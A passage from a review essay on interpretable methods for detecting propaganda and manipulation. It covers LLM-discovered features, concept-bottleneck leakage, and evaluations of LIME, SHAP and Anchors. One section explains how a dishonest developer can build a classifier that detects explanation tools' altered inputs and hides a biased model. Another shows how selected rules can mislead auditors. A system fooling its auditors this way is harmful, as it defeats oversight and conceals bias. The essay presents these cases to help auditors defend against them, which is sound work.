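P(first text named | cited) = σ(Δ + β)

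where β is its preference for the first position. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that it cites the feature and names the first text.

Suppose γ is −2 and β is 0.3. If two texts have equal scores, the language model cites the feature 21% of the time, and when it does, it names the first text 57% of the time. If their scores differ by 2, it cites the feature 50% of the time. It then names the higher-scoring text 91% of the time if that text comes first and 85% of the time if it comes second. Software finds the scores, γ and β that make the language model's actual answers most probable, with a small penalty on large scores. The fit also uses the cases where the language model doesn't cite a feature, because a feature it rarely cites for a pair probably differs little between the two texts. A final check removes features whose estimated scores are mostly noise.

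The habits can be strong. In another experiment in the same study, four language models each chose the better of two school essays and listed their reasons. With the largest position coefficient, 2.6 in size, a model would choose the essay in one position 93% of the time if the essays were equally good. The reasons were also partly habitual. When the researchers predicted a model's reasons from how often it usually cited each quality, adding the estimated differences between the two essays reduced the squared error by only 3% to 23%.

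The correction covers only these two habits. If a language model consistently mistakes formal writing for coldness, the statistical model's estimates of coldness will be precise but wrong. Arnaudo and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true scores as the number of texts grows, but the proof assumes that the language model behaves as the equations describe. It also covers only a single feature, with every text compared with every other.

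### Cover letters with known features

To test whether the method finds the right features, Arnaudo and colleagues needed texts whose features they already knew. They had a language model write 200 cover letters for a security engineering job at Google, and planted properties such as years of experience, knowledge of Python and open-source work. Sixteen of these were relevant targets. The researchers kept them nearly uncorrelated with one another and limited their correlation with letter length.

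For comparison, GPT-5.4 read all 200 letters at once and proposed features, and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini scored each letter on them. In the table, a feature is "clean" if its scores follow exactly one planted property.

| Method | Cost | Planted properties found | Clean features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison with the statistical model | $3.45 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 21 |
| Direct prompting | $0.26 | 13 of 16 | 13 of 21 |
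| Direct prompting, averaging repeated scores | $3.42 | 13 of 16 | 14 of 21 |
| Features from pairwise comparison, scored directly with repeats | $6.54 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 21 |

Repeated scoring did not help direct prompting find the three missing properties, because GPT-5.4 had never proposed features for them. The last row shows that most of the gain comes from finding features through comparison. The statistical model mainly helps to keep the features distinct, and costs about half as much as repeated scoring.

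The perfect score is somewhat lucky. When the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled comparisons, it usually found 14 or 15 properties. They also ran both methods on the same resampled letters, a fairer contrast, and the pairwise method found about two more properties on average. The test is also easier than detecting manipulation would be, because insults, fear and exaggeration often occur together in real propaganda, which makes them harder to separate than Python skills and years of experience.

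Still, $3.45 for 200 letters is less than two cents each, whereas Hamilton and colleagues expected to pay three experts $4.50 per sentence.

### Which reply changed someone's mind?

On ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Gong and colleagues also used, people who post an opinion award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan and colleagues turned these awards into a prediction task. They paired each reply that had earned a delta with the most similar reply to the same post that had not, which gave 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. Software has to predict which reply in each pair earned the delta. Because both replies answer the same post, it cannot succeed merely by learning which opinions people give up easily.

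*Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes deltas that mark full reversals from those that mark modifications, where posters qualify their position, or concessions, where they grant a good point without fully changing their minds.

Arnaudo and colleagues took 300 replies from the training data and had GPT-5.4 mini make 6,000 comparisons between replies to different posts. It cited 17,724 distinct phrases, which GPT-5.4 grouped into 45 features. The researchers dropped three categories, including features that described the original post, which left 29 features, and 16 of these passed the reliability check. GPT-5.4 mini then rated each reply from 0 to 10 on every feature, and the researchers trained a logistic regression on 400 pairs. The statistical model helped choose the 16 features, but the accuracies in the table are based on GPT-5.4 mini's 0-to-10 ratings. Scoring the 16 features by pairwise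 comparison instead gave almost the same accuracy, 61.5%.

| Input to the classifier | Number of inputs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features of Tan and colleagues | 3,205 | 63.75% | 60.4–67.0 |
| All discovered features | 29 | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0 |
| Reliable discovered features | 16 | 62.1% | 58.9–65.5 |
| Embeddings | 3,072 | 61.6% | 58.3–65.0 |
| Features GPT-5.4 proposed without seeing any data | 16 | 61.25% | 58.0–64.6 |
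| Features GPT-5.4 proposed after reading 1,504 replies | 42 | 59.9% | 56.5–63.3 |
| Reply length | 1 | 59.25% | 55.9–62.8 |
| No classifier: a language model picks the winner | – | 56.9% | 54.2–59.9 |

Sixteen readable features do about as well as thousands of opaque numbers, which is a good result for interpretability. But the intervals overlap so much that the order of the methods is uncertain. The 16 features got 497 of the 800 test pairs right, the hand-built features 510 and reply length 474. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two methods are equal, and a direct comparison would be more sensitive because every method was tested on the same pairs. But the 16 features' 23-pair lead over length would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 138 pairs that one method got right and the other got wrong.

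The discovered features predict only seven more pairs correctly than the features GPT-5.4 proposed without any data, so the 6,000 comparisons improved prediction very little. The discovered features do describe the replies more fully, because they overlap less with one another.

All the methods also score close to the study's best result, which is itself low. The embeddings reached that result, 64.9%, when trained on all 3,411 eligible pairs instead of 400. This is less than six points above the score for reply length, while a typical interval is nearly seven points wide. Because the strong neural network hardly beats a word count, the task cannot show much about whether readable features match it.

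As with the UKP arguments, length may explain much of the apparent link between the features and winning. Arnaudo and colleagues found that the winning reply scored higher on concrete illustration in 60.4% of pairs, on counterexamples in 58.1% and on evidence in 57.5%. Of the 29 features, 19 were significantly associated with winning and none with losing. But the longer reply also won about 59% of the time, and the feature percentages are not adjusted for length. Confrontational tone, one of the few features that might suggest manipulation, was higher in the winning reply in 48.5% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance.

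### A much higher score on the same forum

In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) report up to 82% accuracy on Tan and colleagues' data. They took eight features from psychological experiments, including how interesting a message would be if true, how shareable it is and how truthful it seems. Three language models rated the replies on each feature from 1 to 5. A regression trained on measured changes in people's beliefs turned the ratings into a further score, and a random forest made the final prediction by combining the votes of 300 decision trees.

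| Language model | Picks the more persuasive reply | Rates features for the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.7% | 72.6% |

Hoang and colleagues conclude that language models are better at rating individual features than at judging persuasion directly. They may be right, but Gemma's 25-point gain from the same texts could also come from the order of the replies. Each language model rated the successful and unsuccessful replies together, and the researchers do not mention shuffling them. If the successful reply always came first, any tendency to rate the first reply higher or lower would have let the random forest identify the successful one. Arnaudo and colleagues added β to their equations to account for this kind of tendency. Repeating the experiment with the order shuffled, or with one reply per request, would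 show whether order contributed to the gain.

One of the eight features is nearly the same as the verdict. Hoang and colleagues call it "influential", but their instructions to the language models called it "persuasive". Saying that a reply probably changed someone's mind because it is persuasive explains nothing. The meaning of the other features depends on who rates them. The language models' ratings agreed best on positive tone, with a correlation of up to 0.64, and less well on "interesting if true", one of the strongest predictors. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check any of the ratings against human ones.

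The final step, a random forest, is also not readable, because it has no single weight for each feature. The researchers instead measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording the loss of accuracy. Truthfulness was consistently among the least important features. These importance scores describe the forest's average behaviour and cannot show why it chose a particular reply.

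### Adjectives as evidence of hate speech

Hate speech is closer to manipulation than successful argument is, because calling a text hateful or manipulative accuses its writer. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck for hate speech and for counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hate speech, in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*. Their concepts are adjectives chosen by social scientists, such as "degrading", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory". The researchers ask Llama 3.1 whether each adjective describes the text and use the probability that the answer begins with "yes" as the score.

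Averaged over five datasets, a small neural network that used only these scores reached a macro-F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.713 for XLM-RoBERTa-large, a large neural network trained on the texts themselves. The bottleneck model scored higher on two datasets and was furthest behind, at 0.630 against 0.746, on a task that requires distinguishing types of counter speech, such as facts, humour and questions. Replacing the small network with logistic regression gives an average of 0.670, so a classifier with readable weights does only slightly worse. These datasets provide better evidence than ChangeMyView that named features can come close to a well-trained network, because the networks do much better than chance on them.

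The explanations are less convincing than the accuracy. In one example, the bottleneck attributes the adjectives "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" to a reply, when they describe the earlier message that the writer was answering. The researchers also asked 15 colleagues to rate the five adjectives that mattered most for each of several predictions. The colleagues rated 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. They rated 62% relevant for replies classified as facts, but only 25% for replies classified as questions.

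### Scores that carry more than their names

Even when the last step is a readable logistic regression, the neural network that produces the scores can make the explanation wrong. The network may score features incorrectly, and Butler and colleagues point out that these errors become part of the classifier's inputs. A subtler problem is leakage, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models (2025)* defines as a representation containing information from outside the set of concepts.

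Feng and colleagues give an example from bird classification. A person asked whether a bird has a grey breast will answer 0 if it does not. A model that gives graded scores might give the same bird 0.2 because its head is grey, and the classifier can use that information about the head to identify the species.

The same thing can happen with propaganda. Suppose neither of two articles contains loaded language, but the scoring model gives 0.2 to articles from a propaganda outlet and 0.1 to articles from a news agency because it responds slightly to each outlet's style. A classifier can learn to multiply the score by 40 and subtract 6.

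| Article | True value | Score | 40 × score − 6 | Probability of propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda outlet | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| News agency | 0 | 0.1 | −2 | 0.12 |

The classifier labels both articles correctly. According to its explanation, loaded language contributed 8 to the first article's score, and the arithmetic is correct. But that article contains no loaded language, and the classifier has instead detected which outlet published it.

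Training can encourage leakage. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) first score each text on each concept by how similar their embeddings are. They assign each concept to one class, then "correct" the scores by setting a text's score to zero for any concept whose class differs from the text's label. A network is trained to reproduce the corrected scores. On film reviews, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary black-box model. But if "strong acting" belonged to the positive class, a review that praised the acting and panned the film would get a zero for that concept, and the network would have to predict the overall verdict to reproduce that score. Part of the gain may therefore come from leakage.

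Asking a model about several features at once can also make its scores for them less distinct. Teachers who like an essay may give it higher marks on every trait, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve language models scored essays on several traits, and the trait scores still had an average correlation of 0.26 after the researchers controlled for each essay's overall quality. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria are in the same request.

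Asking about one criterion at a time avoids this but takes many more requests. Sun and colleagues calculate that scoring 560,000 texts on 476 concepts separately would take over 266 million. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses one-at-a-time scoring, and Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used it for their adjectives. Arnaudo, Hoang and Butler, each with colleagues, asked for many features together.

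### Measuring and limiting leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a way to measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value c, predicted score ĉ and label y, the central quantity is

I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)

A positive difference means that the score contains more information about the label than the concept's true value does. In the example with two outlets, suppose that half the articles are propaganda and none contains loaded language. The true value is always 0, so it provides no information about the label. The score identifies the label every time, which provides 1 bit of information, so the difference is 1 bit. A second measure compares concepts with each other and is positive if two scores are more closely related than the true values are.

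Both measures require the true values, so somebody has to label at least a sample of texts. Arnaudo and colleagues already had true values for their cover letters. They calculated how strongly each planted property correlated with features that mainly tracked a different property. The average was 0.090 for their method and 0.109 for direct prompting. Both figures are low, since chance alone would produce an average absolute correlation of about 0.06 with 200 letters.

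A model can have a low leakage score and still give a poor explanation. *Measuring What Matters (2026)* finds that one of four image models has almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't explain the prediction.

The simplest way to reduce leakage is to allow only yes-or-no answers. Rounding turns both 0.2 and 0.1 into 0, so the two outlets become indistinguishable and the classifier can only guess on these articles. That is the correct result if loaded language is its only feature. However, yes-or-no answers lose real differences of degree, and a language model can still wrongly answer "yes" more often for one outlet than for another.

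### Can people check the scores?

Defenders of concept bottlenecks can reply that people do not have to trust the scoring model, because they can check its answers one at a time. A moderator who sees "mocks an opponent: yes" can read the post and correct the answer if it is wrong, and the classifier will then recalculate its verdict. Nobody can check and correct the 3,072 numbers in an embedding this way. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models (2026)* goes further and argues that leakage need not make a model less interpretable or prevent people from correcting its concepts.

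The reply is strong for clear yes-or-no questions but much weaker for graded scores. No reader can tell whether an article's loaded language deserves 0.1 or 0.2, and Feng and colleagues make the same objection to graded concepts in general. Correcting a leaky score can even make the verdict wrong. If a moderator notices that the article from the propaganda outlet has no loaded language and rightly changes its score from 0.2 to 0, the probability of propaganda falls from 0.88 to 0.002.

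Checking single posts also misses errors that only show up across many of them. An auditor could draw 50 propaganda texts and 50 others, have people answer each question without seeing the language model's answers, and compare the model's error rates in the two groups. For 16 features, this takes 1,600 judgements. If the model wrongly reports mockery in 15 of the propaganda texts and only 5 of the others, the feature is partly measuring something other than mockery.

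## Testing explanations added to opaque text detectors

A moderator can correct the answers in a concept bottleneck, but a detector such as RoBERTa works directly from a text's words and has no named features to correct. People can still learn something about it by altering a text and recording how the verdict changes. LIME, SHAP and Anchors, three widely used post-hoc methods, automate this. They don't need the detector's weights, so they work on any detector that accepts a text and returns a verdict.

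### From altered copies to word scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain a single verdict, the software works in four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the text and removes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the detector on every copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
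4. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the scores from which words are present, using only a small number of words, often ten.

The last step looks for the sum g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the detector's score for copy z and π(z) is the weight of that copy. The result looks like the table of contributions for a logistic regression, but it describes the detector only for texts similar to the one in question.

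SHAP divides the score among the words with a rule from game theory, which mathematicians devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that this is the only additive way of dividing a score that has a certain set of desirable properties. In a text of n words, the contribution of word i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

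S ranges over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the detector's score when only those words are present. The first bracket is the share of all orders of adding words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second is the change in score when word i is added to S. The contribution is therefore the average change in score from adding word i, over all orders.

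Suppose a propaganda detector's score for a post depends on only two of its words, "corrupt" and "traitors".

| Words left in the post | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Only "corrupt" | 0.4 |
| Only "traitors" | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The two words can be added in two orders. "Corrupt" adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. "Traitors" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.35. The two contributions sum to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

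Alone, "corrupt" would add 0.3 and "traitors" 0.2. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both words are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. LIME may split it differently. If it halves the weight of a copy for each missing word, the best-fitting sum gives "corrupt" 0.50 and "traitors" 0.40. Neither result is a mistake, since a list of single-word scores cannot separately show an effect that depends on both words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis on explanations for tasks such as fact-checking, describes methods that score pairs or groups of words to capture such effects.

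SHAP also relies on approximations when it is applied to real texts. A 100-word post has about 10³⁰ possible sets of words, far too many to try, so the software estimates the contributions from a much smaller number of sets. A neural network cannot ignore a word, so the software usually replaces it with a blank marker. The detector may react to the marker as well as to the missing word.

### Words that earn credit and words that suffice

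LIME's scores can mislead someone who applies them to another text. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" makes a positive verdict more likely, but in "This movie is not good" it does the opposite. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaced the scores with an if-then rule, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the verdict is positive". The rule's precision is the share of altered texts keeping those words that get the same verdict from the detector. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen minimum, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%.

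The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each word of the text in turn. To test each candidate rule, it replaces words outside the rule with similar ones of the same part of speech and checks how often the detector's classification stays the same. It keeps the candidate with the highest estimated precision and continues adding words until the rule meets the precision target with enough statistical confidence. Short rules are preferable because they apply to more texts.

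An anchor shows which words are enough for a verdict, while SHAP shows how much each word contributes to the score. If a platform flags every post that scores above 0.5, "corrupt" and "traitors" are enough only together. If it lowers the threshold to 0.35, "corrupt" is enough alone, because it produces a score of 0.4. SHAP's contributions are 0.45 and 0.35 in both cases, since they don't depend on the threshold. A writer who wants the post back online could delete either word at the higher threshold, but would have to delete "corrupt" at the lower one.

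In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) argues that both kinds of explanation can be correct and that researchers often compare methods as if there were only one right answer. One of her examples is an invented film-review model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", and otherwise 0. For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the words "very" and "good" fully determine the score of 0.9. SHAP nevertheless gives "nice" 0.367 and "very" only 0.116, because "nice" would matter a lot if "good" were missing.

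Each kind of explanation also has its own failings. Camburu describes a model that scores only the smell of a beer and links each opinion to the nearest aspect mentioned. For the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", SHAP gives "horrible" slightly more weight than "peculiar", even though the model does not use "horrible" for this review. This happens because SHAP also considers versions of the review with words deleted, and without "Tastes", the aspect nearest to "horrible" is "smell". The smallest sufficient set goes wrong when features cancel out. If a model adds up opinions and a review praises the smell as much as it criticises the taste, the set can omit both opinions. For a propaganda detector, such an explanation might leave out both an insult and the cited source that offset it.

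### An evaluation on machine-written text

Such examples don't show how well the methods work on real detectors. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested all three methods on software that tries to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's. This task differs from manipulation detection, since a machine-written answer can be honest, but it is relevant because readers have few intuitions about which features a detector should use. Most earlier evaluations used tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive, where readers can easily guess that "awful" matters.

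The researchers tested three detectors on 305 answers to questions on subjects such as finance and medicine, each answer 50 to 150 words long. Two were versions of RoBERTa, with accuracies of 99% and 92% on these texts. The third, DetectGPT, makes small changes to a text and measures how much they lower its probability under a language model. It was 74% accurate in a configuration that the researchers used because it ran faster.

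Two tests checked whether the explanations were faithful to the detector. The first used hybrid texts that mixed sentences from human and machine-written answers. If the detector labelled a hybrid "machine", a faithful explanation should have given its highest score to a word from a machine-written sentence. The second, an erasure test, masked words in order of importance and recorded how often the detector's verdict changed.

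Three tests measured stability. The first ran each explanation method five times on the same text and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The second replaced a single word without changing the detector's verdict, then compared explanations for the rest of the text. The third used a language model to rewrite the end of a text until the verdict flipped. A good explanation should then give more weight to the new ending than to either the old ending or the opening that both versions share.

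| Test | Random scores | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid text: top word from the right source | 56.5% | 54.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% |
| Correct verdicts flipped by masking ten words | 51.2% | 46.9% | 28.3% | 50.4% |
| Wrong verdicts flipped by masking ten words | 75.1% | 57.3% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Agreement between repeated runs (alpha) | −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Agreement after a one-word change (alpha) | −0.14 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
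| New ending outweighs the old one | 48.6% | 59.8% | 51.2% | 79.9% |
| New ending outweighs the shared opening | 49.8% | 58.7% | 28.9% | 77.4% |

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the most faithful and stable of the three. The hybrid texts support this, although SHAP's lead over random scores is only about 13 points. SHAP did best on the most accurate detector, where its top word came from the right kind of sentence 81% of the time, compared with 63% for random scores. LIME did no better than random overall.

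The erasure test is much less favourable. Masking SHAP's ten most important words flipped 50.4% of the correct verdicts, while masking ten random words flipped 51.2%. Either SHAP failed to find the words that mattered most, or the test does not work for these detectors. The latter is plausible because missing words may themselves be a sign of who wrote a text, so ten blanks in a short answer could change the verdict wherever they are. Schoenegger and colleagues also note that SHAP averages over many combinations of words, so it does not search for the ten whose joint removal would most affect the verdict. Anchors flipped every wrong verdict, but there were only 105, about three quarters of them from DetectGPT.

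The hybrid test avoids blanks, but it assumes that a detector bases its classification on sentences from the matching source. For a propaganda detector, this assumption could hide the problem an auditor is looking for. Suppose the detector responds to a propaganda outlet's house style. In a hybrid of sentences from that outlet and a news agency, the highest-scoring word would come from the outlet, and the explanation would pass the test whether that word was an insult or a harmless spelling habit.

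SHAP's lead in stability comes partly from its design. The version in the study uses no randomness, so it gave identical explanations every time for the two RoBERTa detectors. A method that always highlighted the first three words would also give identical explanations. DetectGPT is itself random, and the averages imply that SHAP's alpha between runs was only about 0.09 for that detector. The two tests that change the text are more informative, and SHAP led in both.

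The researchers also limited the computation for LIME and Anchors. To match SHAP's running time, they gave LIME at most 1,000 altered copies of each text, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues quoted timings for 5,000 when they introduced the method. More copies should make LIME's scores steadier. Anchors often failed to finish within an hour, so the researchers lowered its precision target from the usual 95% to 75% and restricted the number of samples. The results are for explanations that take half a minute to a few minutes per text on the faster detectors, and both methods might improve with more computing time.

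### The most popular explanations made predictions worse

The same study also tested whether explanations help people understand a detector. The 36 participants all had a background in computer science, and 27 had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw one method applied to one detector.

Participants first saw the detector's verdicts on one set of texts and predicted its verdicts on a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the verdicts on the second set again. The researchers paired texts across the sets so that what participants learned from one could apply to the other. Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

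| Method | Correct before | Correct after | "I understand why" | "I understand how it works" | "This will help me predict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

People liked LIME best, but it was the only method that made their predictions worse. Out of 216 predictions per method, LIME users got 160 right before seeing the explanations and 139 afterwards. SHAP users got five more right afterwards and Anchors users got one more, but either gain could easily be due to chance.

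The contrast between participants' ratings and their performance was sharpest for the RoBERTa detector with 92% accuracy. Participants gave LIME's explanations an average of 4.00 for understanding this detector's decisions, the highest rating in the study. Their accuracy at predicting those decisions then fell from 68.1% to 56.9%. In the hybrid test on this detector, LIME's top word came from the right kind of sentence only 40% of the time, less often than a random word. Participants could not have noticed this, because they had no independent knowledge of what the detector relied on.

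Schoenegger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006 for LIME's overall drop. This probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats all 216 predictions as independent although they come from only 12 people. The study also had no group that made the second round of predictions without seeing explanations, so tiredness or practice could explain some or all of the drop. The comparison between methods is fairer, since everyone went through the same procedure. The researchers suspect that LIME was popular partly because it shows ten words while SHAP scores every word in the text, but they did not test this.

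Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced Anchors, reported that it helped people predict a model's behaviour with less effort and higher precision than LIME-style explanations or no explanation. The two findings are compatible, because Ribeiro and colleagues measured precision only on cases where a person felt able to make a prediction, so someone who answers rarely but correctly scores well. An anchor such as "not bad" also matches what readers already know about film reviews, whereas no comparable phrase identifies ChatGPT.

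It is unclear which of these situations is closer to manipulation. Readers recognise an insult as easily as praise in a film review, but most could not say how the grammar of a propaganda article differs from that of ordinary news. They may also be too ready to accept an explanation that highlights an insult, even if the detector responded to something else. Sun treats an explanation's usefulness as separate from its plausibility and faithfulness, and as something researchers must measure directly. The ratings of LIME support doing so.

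### Leads for an auditor

Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users, but they see some value in using them to explore a model or a dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an example of this use when they introduced LIME. They trained a support vector machine, the type of model Yu and colleagues later used to detect propaganda, to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that one classification depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers.

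The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that could not be detected from its accuracy, because the held-out posts had the same headers. Without the headers, it relied on the names of frequent posters instead.

An explanation used in this way does not have to be reliable every time. When LIME highlights "Posting", the developer can check whether the word matters by counting it in the data and retraining without it. If LIME had highlighted an irrelevant word, the developer would have lost some time, but nobody would have been misled. An auditor of a propaganda detector could test an outlet's name in the same way. A reader who sees a highlighted word next to a warning label cannot run this check, and a person whose post a platform removed rarely can either.

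The method can still miss a shortcut. LIME's usual inputs for text record only whether each word is present, so its explanations cannot show that a detector responds to word order or paragraph length. An auditor who sees only sensible words might wrongly clear such a detector.

### Equal contributions, different behaviour

Some weaknesses follow from the form of the explanation, so better software will not remove them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) proves the result Oh reports, that attribution methods may do no better than random guessing. The proof covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's score and a baseline. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their explanations.

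A case with a single feature shows how such a method can fail. Suppose an article contains four loaded words, and the baseline is an article with none, which scores 0. Detector A adds 0.2 for every loaded word, so the article scores 0.8. Detector B reaches 1.0 at two loaded words and then subtracts 0.1 for each further one, perhaps because it has learned that very heated articles are usually satire, so it also scores the article 0.8. A complete method must assign the whole 0.8 to loaded words in both cases. Yet a fifth loaded word would raise A's score to 1.0 and lower B's to 0.7. Someone who knows only the contribution cannot tell whether another loaded word would raise or lower the score.

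The theorem assumes that features can take many values and that the model is flexible enough for its output to vary nonlinearly between them, as neural networks easily are. It proves that the methods can fail, but not that they fail on any particular detector. It also doesn't apply directly to explanations that treat each word as either present or absent, because those features have no intermediate values.

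Even then, two detectors with the same SHAP contributions can respond differently to the same edit. A second detector might give the earlier post 0.1 with neither word, 0.55 with only "corrupt", 0.45 with only "traitors" and 0.9 with both. SHAP again assigns 0.45 to "corrupt" and 0.35 to "traitors". If the threshold is 0.5 and the writer deletes "traitors", the first detector no longer flags the post because its score falls to 0.4, but the second still flags it with a score of 0.55.

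Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, someone can test whether the detector would stop flagging the post without "traitors" by deleting the word and running the detector again. This takes less computation than SHAP and gives an exact answer, but it requires access to the detector, which a writer usually lacks. It also requires knowing what to test, and attributions can help with that, as they did with the message headers.

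*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related proof that it calls "significantly bleaker", because contributions for single features can misrepresent even very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes assigning contributions to groups of features instead. In the example with two words, the pair would receive the full 0.8, and nobody would have to decide how to split the part that depends on both. The explanation becomes less specific, but it no longer suggests that each word has a fixed effect.

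For correlated features, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging SHAP's contributions over several models, which makes the feature ranking more stable when a developer retrains a detector. But the average describes the whole set of models, and a person whose post was removed wants an explanation of the specific model that removed it.

### A detector that recognises the test

LIME and SHAP learn about a model mainly from altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. *SHLIME* (2025) replicates such an attack on data about COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending, and tests ways to make the two methods more robust.

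The attacker builds a system from a biased model that decides according to race, a harmless-looking model that decides by some irrelevant feature, and a classifier trained to distinguish real records from altered ones. The system uses the biased model for real records and the harmless-looking one for altered records. Its decisions about real people therefore remain racist, but LIME and SHAP produce explanations in which race hardly matters, because they test the system mostly on altered records.

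The attack should be easier on text. If the explanation software replaces words with blank markers, the system only has to check for them. A platform's detector could flag every article from an outlet the platform dislikes, but switch to counting loaded words whenever a text contains a marker. LIME would then attribute the flags to loaded words.

The attack requires a developer who wants to deceive and can guess how the auditor will test the system. Most developers have no such plan, so the result gives little reason to think that a typical explanation is false. It does undermine attributions that a company offers as evidence about its own product. An auditor can make the deception harder by using altered texts that read naturally, such as those Anchors produces by swapping words for similar ones. A more direct test would be to submit the same complete article under two outlet names. Neither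 version looks altered, so a system that decides by outlet would classify them differently.

### Trusting a model for the wrong reasons

An explanation can also mislead people without any trick inside the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students and data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They first asked 47 students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

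The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the preferred features. They also produced three sets of if-then rules to explain the model. All three had high fidelity, meaning they gave the same verdict as the model in nearly every case. In the main experiment, 41 students each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

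| What the students saw | Same verdict as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the preferred features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the preferred features | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be chance. The instructions had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

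Misleading rules can match a model closely because the features they cite can correlate with the ones the model uses. Rudin noted this about COMPAS, where race correlates with other facts about a defendant. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect. In their example, two features always have the same value, and the model uses the forbidden one while the explanation cites the acceptable one.

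The experiment shows that high fidelity is not enough to make an explanation trustworthy. The researchers knew what the students wanted to see and deliberately searched for rules that would satisfy them. LIME and SHAP do not search for pleasing features, so the study does not show how often ordinary explanations mislead by accident.

As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six of the remaining students explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one said they would trust it. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate. The students also already knew to ask about race, whereas someone testing a propaganda detector would first have to suspect that it relied on the outlet's name.

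## Propaganda detectors on news outlets they were not trained on

Some detectors separate propaganda from ordinary news almost perfectly, as long as the test articles come from the same outlets as the training articles. For *Exposing propaganda*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024) built a corpus of news about the war in Ukraine. The propaganda comes from five websites that appeared after the Russian invasion of February 2022. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign interference, had identified them as propaganda sources. The ordinary news comes from established outlets such as the Associated Press and Le Monde. The researchers divided the articles at random into training and test sets.

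| Detector | Input | English accuracy | French accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, or CamemBERT for French | The text itself | 99.7% | 99.7% |
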